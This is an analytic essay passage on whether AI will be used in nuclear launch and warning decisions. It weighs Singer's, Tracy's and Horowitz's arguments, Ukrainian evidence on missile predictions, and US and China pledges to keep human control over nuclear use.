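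"Never" is also a stronger claim when it covers many governments. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 99 percent chance of going a decade without automating a launch decision, the chance that all nine would go three decades without doing so would be 0.99^27, or about 76 percent. That leaves a 24 percent chance that at least one would automate the decision. This figure is no more reliable than the 47 percent for twenty paths, for the same reasons. But the calculation shows that someone could agree with Singer about almost every leader and still reject his general conclusion.

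Singer also addresses a narrow case when he says that leaders won't blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. A reader commenting on his article asked whether a leader would really refuse to consult the best adviser available, even as one among several. If the leader did consult the machine, it could help to form the judgement that the leader followed.

Singer is probably right about the next few years in the United States, where law, habit and secure submarines all favour human control. His evidence is much weaker for a frightened government with a small arsenal twenty years from now.

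### Why not wait for better evidence?

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to critics such as Nordmann in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that refusing to discuss speculative possibilities would leave society unprepared for some of the problems that did arise. She also thought that people's values should help decide which possibilities they examine, so remoteness alone is not a good enough reason to ignore a scenario.

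If there were a 50 percent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear war that kills ten million, the expected deaths would be 500 from the accident and 10,000 from the war. Someone who considered only the more likely event would neglect the one with twenty times the expected harm.

Investigators can learn from plane crashes, but a first nuclear war might kill millions of people and destroy the institutions that would investigate it. It would therefore be reckless to wait for a documented case before taking any precautions.

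This is a good reason to study the danger, but a weaker reason to believe any particular scenario. If the true chance of the nuclear war in the example were 1 in 1,000,000, the average would fall to 10 deaths and the ordinary accident would matter more. An analyst who is guessing at the probability may not be able to tell the two cases apart.

Precautions can also do harm. A government that banned machine learning from missile warning might prevent a new kind of false alarm but lose a tool that would have exposed a familiar kind. A serious possibility of harm is not enough to justify action, because it would justify both installing the software and banning it. The argument for acting before the first case is strongest for steps that are inexpensive, easy to reverse and useful in several scenarios.

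### How earlier predictions turned out

Some predictions about military technology have had a test. Tracy (2026), in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use*, compared what people expected of four Russian weapons with how those weapons performed in Ukraine. Tracy found a mismatch in every case:

| Weapon | Expectation | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | Defences could not stop it | Ukraine has shot it down in about a quarter of attempts |
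| Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile | Harder to stop than Kinzhal | Ukraine had intercepted slightly more than a third by the end of 2024 |
| Oreshnik, a longer-range ballistic missile | Few people expected Russia to use such a weapon, and its first strike caused alarm | The strike did limited damage |
| UMPK, a kit that turns bombs into glide bombs | Little interest | Effective |

Before the war in Ukraine, General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, said there was no defence against hypersonic weapons. In May 2023, Ukrainian crews stopped a Russian Kinzhal missile with Patriot, an American air defence system, using a type of interceptor that the United States first deployed in the late 1990s. Commentators then decided Kinzhal had never been a true hypersonic weapon and moved their expectations to Tsirkon, another Russian missile.

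Tracy chose a type of weapon and then examined the examples that Russia introduced in the war, which makes his result more convincing than a list of predictions chosen because they were known to be wrong. Analysts had expected too much of the hypersonic missiles and too little of the glide bombs. He argues that after a weapon's first use, people usually come to see it as an ordinary part of war. Soldiers in the First World War similarly came to see gas as comparable to high explosives, although many people had imagined a weapon with no defence against it.

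The sample is still only four weapons, from one country in one war. A missile that performs poorly with a conventional warhead may also still be dangerous with a nuclear one, because a government facing six nuclear warheads would take little comfort from a defence that usually misses. If a defence has an independent 25 percent chance of stopping each missile, its chance of stopping all six is 1 in 4,096. Ukraine reportedly did stop six Kinzhals in one attack in May 2023, so either success rates differ greatly between attacks or the report was too favourable.

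Tracy also recognises that nuclear weapons are an exception to his pattern, because people came to regard them as more extraordinary after their use in 1945. He advises asking first how a technology would perform in the kind of war armies fight today. That is sensible for most weapons, but a planner who followed this advice in July 1945 might have treated the atomic bomb as just a bigger bomb.

Predictions about cyber weapons are harder to judge. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993), John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt of RAND suggested that cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg was to the twentieth. Russia's invasion in February 2022 looked like a good test. About an hour before it began, Russian hackers attacked a satellite internet network that Ukraine's forces used, disabling tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The attack was serious but didn't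 decide the campaign, and the fighting soon depended on artillery, missiles and drones. Tracy concludes that predictions of war centred on cyberattacks have failed, although such attacks have played a smaller part in recent conflicts.

Arquilla and Ronfeldt could reply that their idea of cyberwar went beyond hacking and included using better information to find and defeat an enemy. Drones linked to satellite communications do that every day in Ukraine. Their prediction therefore looks wrong if cyberwar means only hacking, but fairly good under the broader definition. Warnings may also help prevent what they describe. Hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, and Ukraine spent years improving its defences before the full-scale invasion.

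In *Beyond the Hype*, an interview published by the Texas National Security Review, Tracy explains that forecasters give too much weight to extreme outcomes, and that their professions and organisations encourage this and rarely hold them to account. That is a reason to discount dramatic claims about AI, but not to assume that its effects will be small. A forecaster who lowered every expectation before the war would have been more accurate about Kinzhal but less accurate about glide bombs. The AI equivalent of glide bombs might be software that few people find frightening, such as programs that sort images or summarise reports.

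### A forecast that could turn out to be wrong

Horowitz offers a more disciplined kind of speculation. He begins with the difference between how reliable a technology is and how reliable its users think it is. He expects this difference to change as people gain experience:

- **Overtrust.** Users think the technology works better than it does. In 2003, false confidence in the Patriot system's ability to tell friend from foe led to the shooting down of friendly aircraft.
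- **Undertrust.** The technology has improved, but users still doubt it. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating ones that already worked well.
- **Calibration.** Experience has brought belief and performance roughly into line.

Trusting a warning program too much or too little could be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. Too much trust produces automation bias, while an officer who trusts the program too little may ignore it when it correctly identifies a false alarm. Horowitz therefore does not expect AI to make nuclear war steadily more or less likely. He thinks the danger is greatest when enthusiasm is high enough that armed forces deploy a system before engineers have solved its safety problems.

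His second condition is the one that Perimeter illustrates: governments that doubt they could retaliate are more tempted by risky automation. Horowitz discusses the two conditions separately, but they can be combined:

| | Confident that it can retaliate | Doubts that it can retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Overtrusts AI | Little need to automate launch, but errors in advice may go unnoticed | Most likely to automate warning or launch unsafely |
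| Undertrusts AI | Keeps old procedures and may miss useful warnings of error | Wants automation but hesitates to rely on it |
| Judges AI accurately | Uses it where tests support it | May knowingly accept some risk of error |

The bottom right cell shows a limit to what better training can do. A government might understand that an automatic system could make a mistake and still prefer it to having no means of retaliation. Teaching its officers about automation bias would not change that choice, but better-protected submarines or missiles might.

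Unlike a story about one imaginary crisis, the model gives researchers something to look for. Several findings would count against it:

- States with secure retaliatory forces automate warning or launch, while more vulnerable states refuse.
- A country's forces become more secure, and it becomes more willing to take risks with automation.
- Warning officers accept as many of a program's mistakes after years of experience as they did at the start.

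Horowitz calls the link between confidence and automation an empirical question that the coming years should help to answer. China's expansion of its nuclear forces may provide one test. If its leaders become more confident that they could retaliate, then under the model they should be less interested in dangerous automation than they otherwise would be.

Russia is already a difficult case for the model. It has a large arsenal that includes missile submarines, yet it has worked on the uncrewed Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz explains this by Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That explanation is reasonable, but believing its conventional forces are weaker is different from doubting that it could retaliate. If supporters of the model can choose a new explanation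 for each country that doesn't fit, no observation will count against the model.

Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring the conditions before they know the outcome. For example, they could rate the security of each country's forces by how many submarines it keeps at sea. To measure trust, they could ask officers how often a warning program makes a mistake and compare the answers with its test record. Officers who guess 1 in 1,000 when the true rate is 1 in 100 are overtrusting it. Without such measurements, a historian could blame any accident on overtrust and any missed opportunity on undertrust, so the model would seem to fit every outcome.

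### Promises that need no probability

Governments can make some decisions without knowing how likely a scenario is. For example, a president who has no intention of letting a machine order a nuclear launch gives up very little by promising never to allow it. The promise could help if a later president might have allowed it, and it changes nothing if none would have.

This reasoning works only where the promise requires little sacrifice. Horowitz points out that a government worried about losing its leaders in a sudden attack may be reluctant to give up automatic retaliation. The promise is therefore likely to be easiest for the governments that need it least. Singer makes a similar point about the United States and China, saying their leaders agreed so easily because they would never have considered the alternative.

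Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The roundtable's *Introduction* describes this as an agreement to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. That description is much broader than the White House wording, which did not rule out AI in sensors, communications or planning software.

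A month later, in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further in one respect, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

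| Commitment | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human involvement in critical actions that inform or carry out a president's decision | How carefully people must check a machine's work, and how long they have to do it |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in warning and advice, and any means of checking compliance |
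| Section 1638, December 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out a president's decision | Software that influences the decision, and every other country |

None of the three commitments is a treaty, and a later administration can replace a posture review. Horowitz lists the United States, China, France and Britain as states that have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His list does not include Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel. Inspectors would also find such a promise hard to check. They can count missiles, but nobody can tell from the outside how much a system does by itself, and a government could change a warning program from advising to acting with a software update.

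The promises also leave mostly undefined what human control requires. A president who approves a machine's recommendation after ten seconds has made a human decision, just as much as one who questions advisers for an hour. The promises don't limit AI in conventional war either, so American forces could follow the first four steps of Johnson's path without breaking them. Even under these rules, the false alarm of 1983 could have led to war if Petrov had reported it as real and a Soviet leader had believed him and given the order himself.
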